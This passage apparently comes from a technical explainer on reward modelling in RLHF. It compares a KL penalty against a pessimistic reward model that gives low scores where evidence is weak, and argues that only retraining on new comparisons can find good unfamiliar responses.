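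The main advantage is that the caution can apply only where the evidence is weak. A KL penalty discourages moving towards a good response as much as moving towards an overrated one if both are equally unlikely under the reference policy. In the three-response example at β = 1, it holds the overrated response C to 5% but also holds the good response B to 50%. Lowering only C's reward instead can let B reach 100%. Using both kinds of caution can reduce performance. Xu and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty to the pessimistic reward lowered the win rate by 4.8 points.

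The resulting reward model probably estimates what people want less accurately for unfamiliar responses, because it gives low scores where evidence is lacking. It would underrate an excellent response of a new kind, just as a pessimistic offline learner would miss an untried dose that worked better than the usual one. But it is better to optimise, because it fits the comparisons about as well as the ordinary model and leads to a good policy without a penalty. Razin and colleagues have already shown that accuracy alone is the wrong standard for a reward model used in training. The cautious model can therefore be good enough to replace the KL penalty without being close to the true reward.

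Retraining the reward model on new comparisons corrects scores that were too low as well as those that were too high, so it can identify unfamiliar responses that are good. Pessimism can't do this, whether it is applied in the reward or through a penalty. Among the methods here, only such retraining reduces the need for caution.
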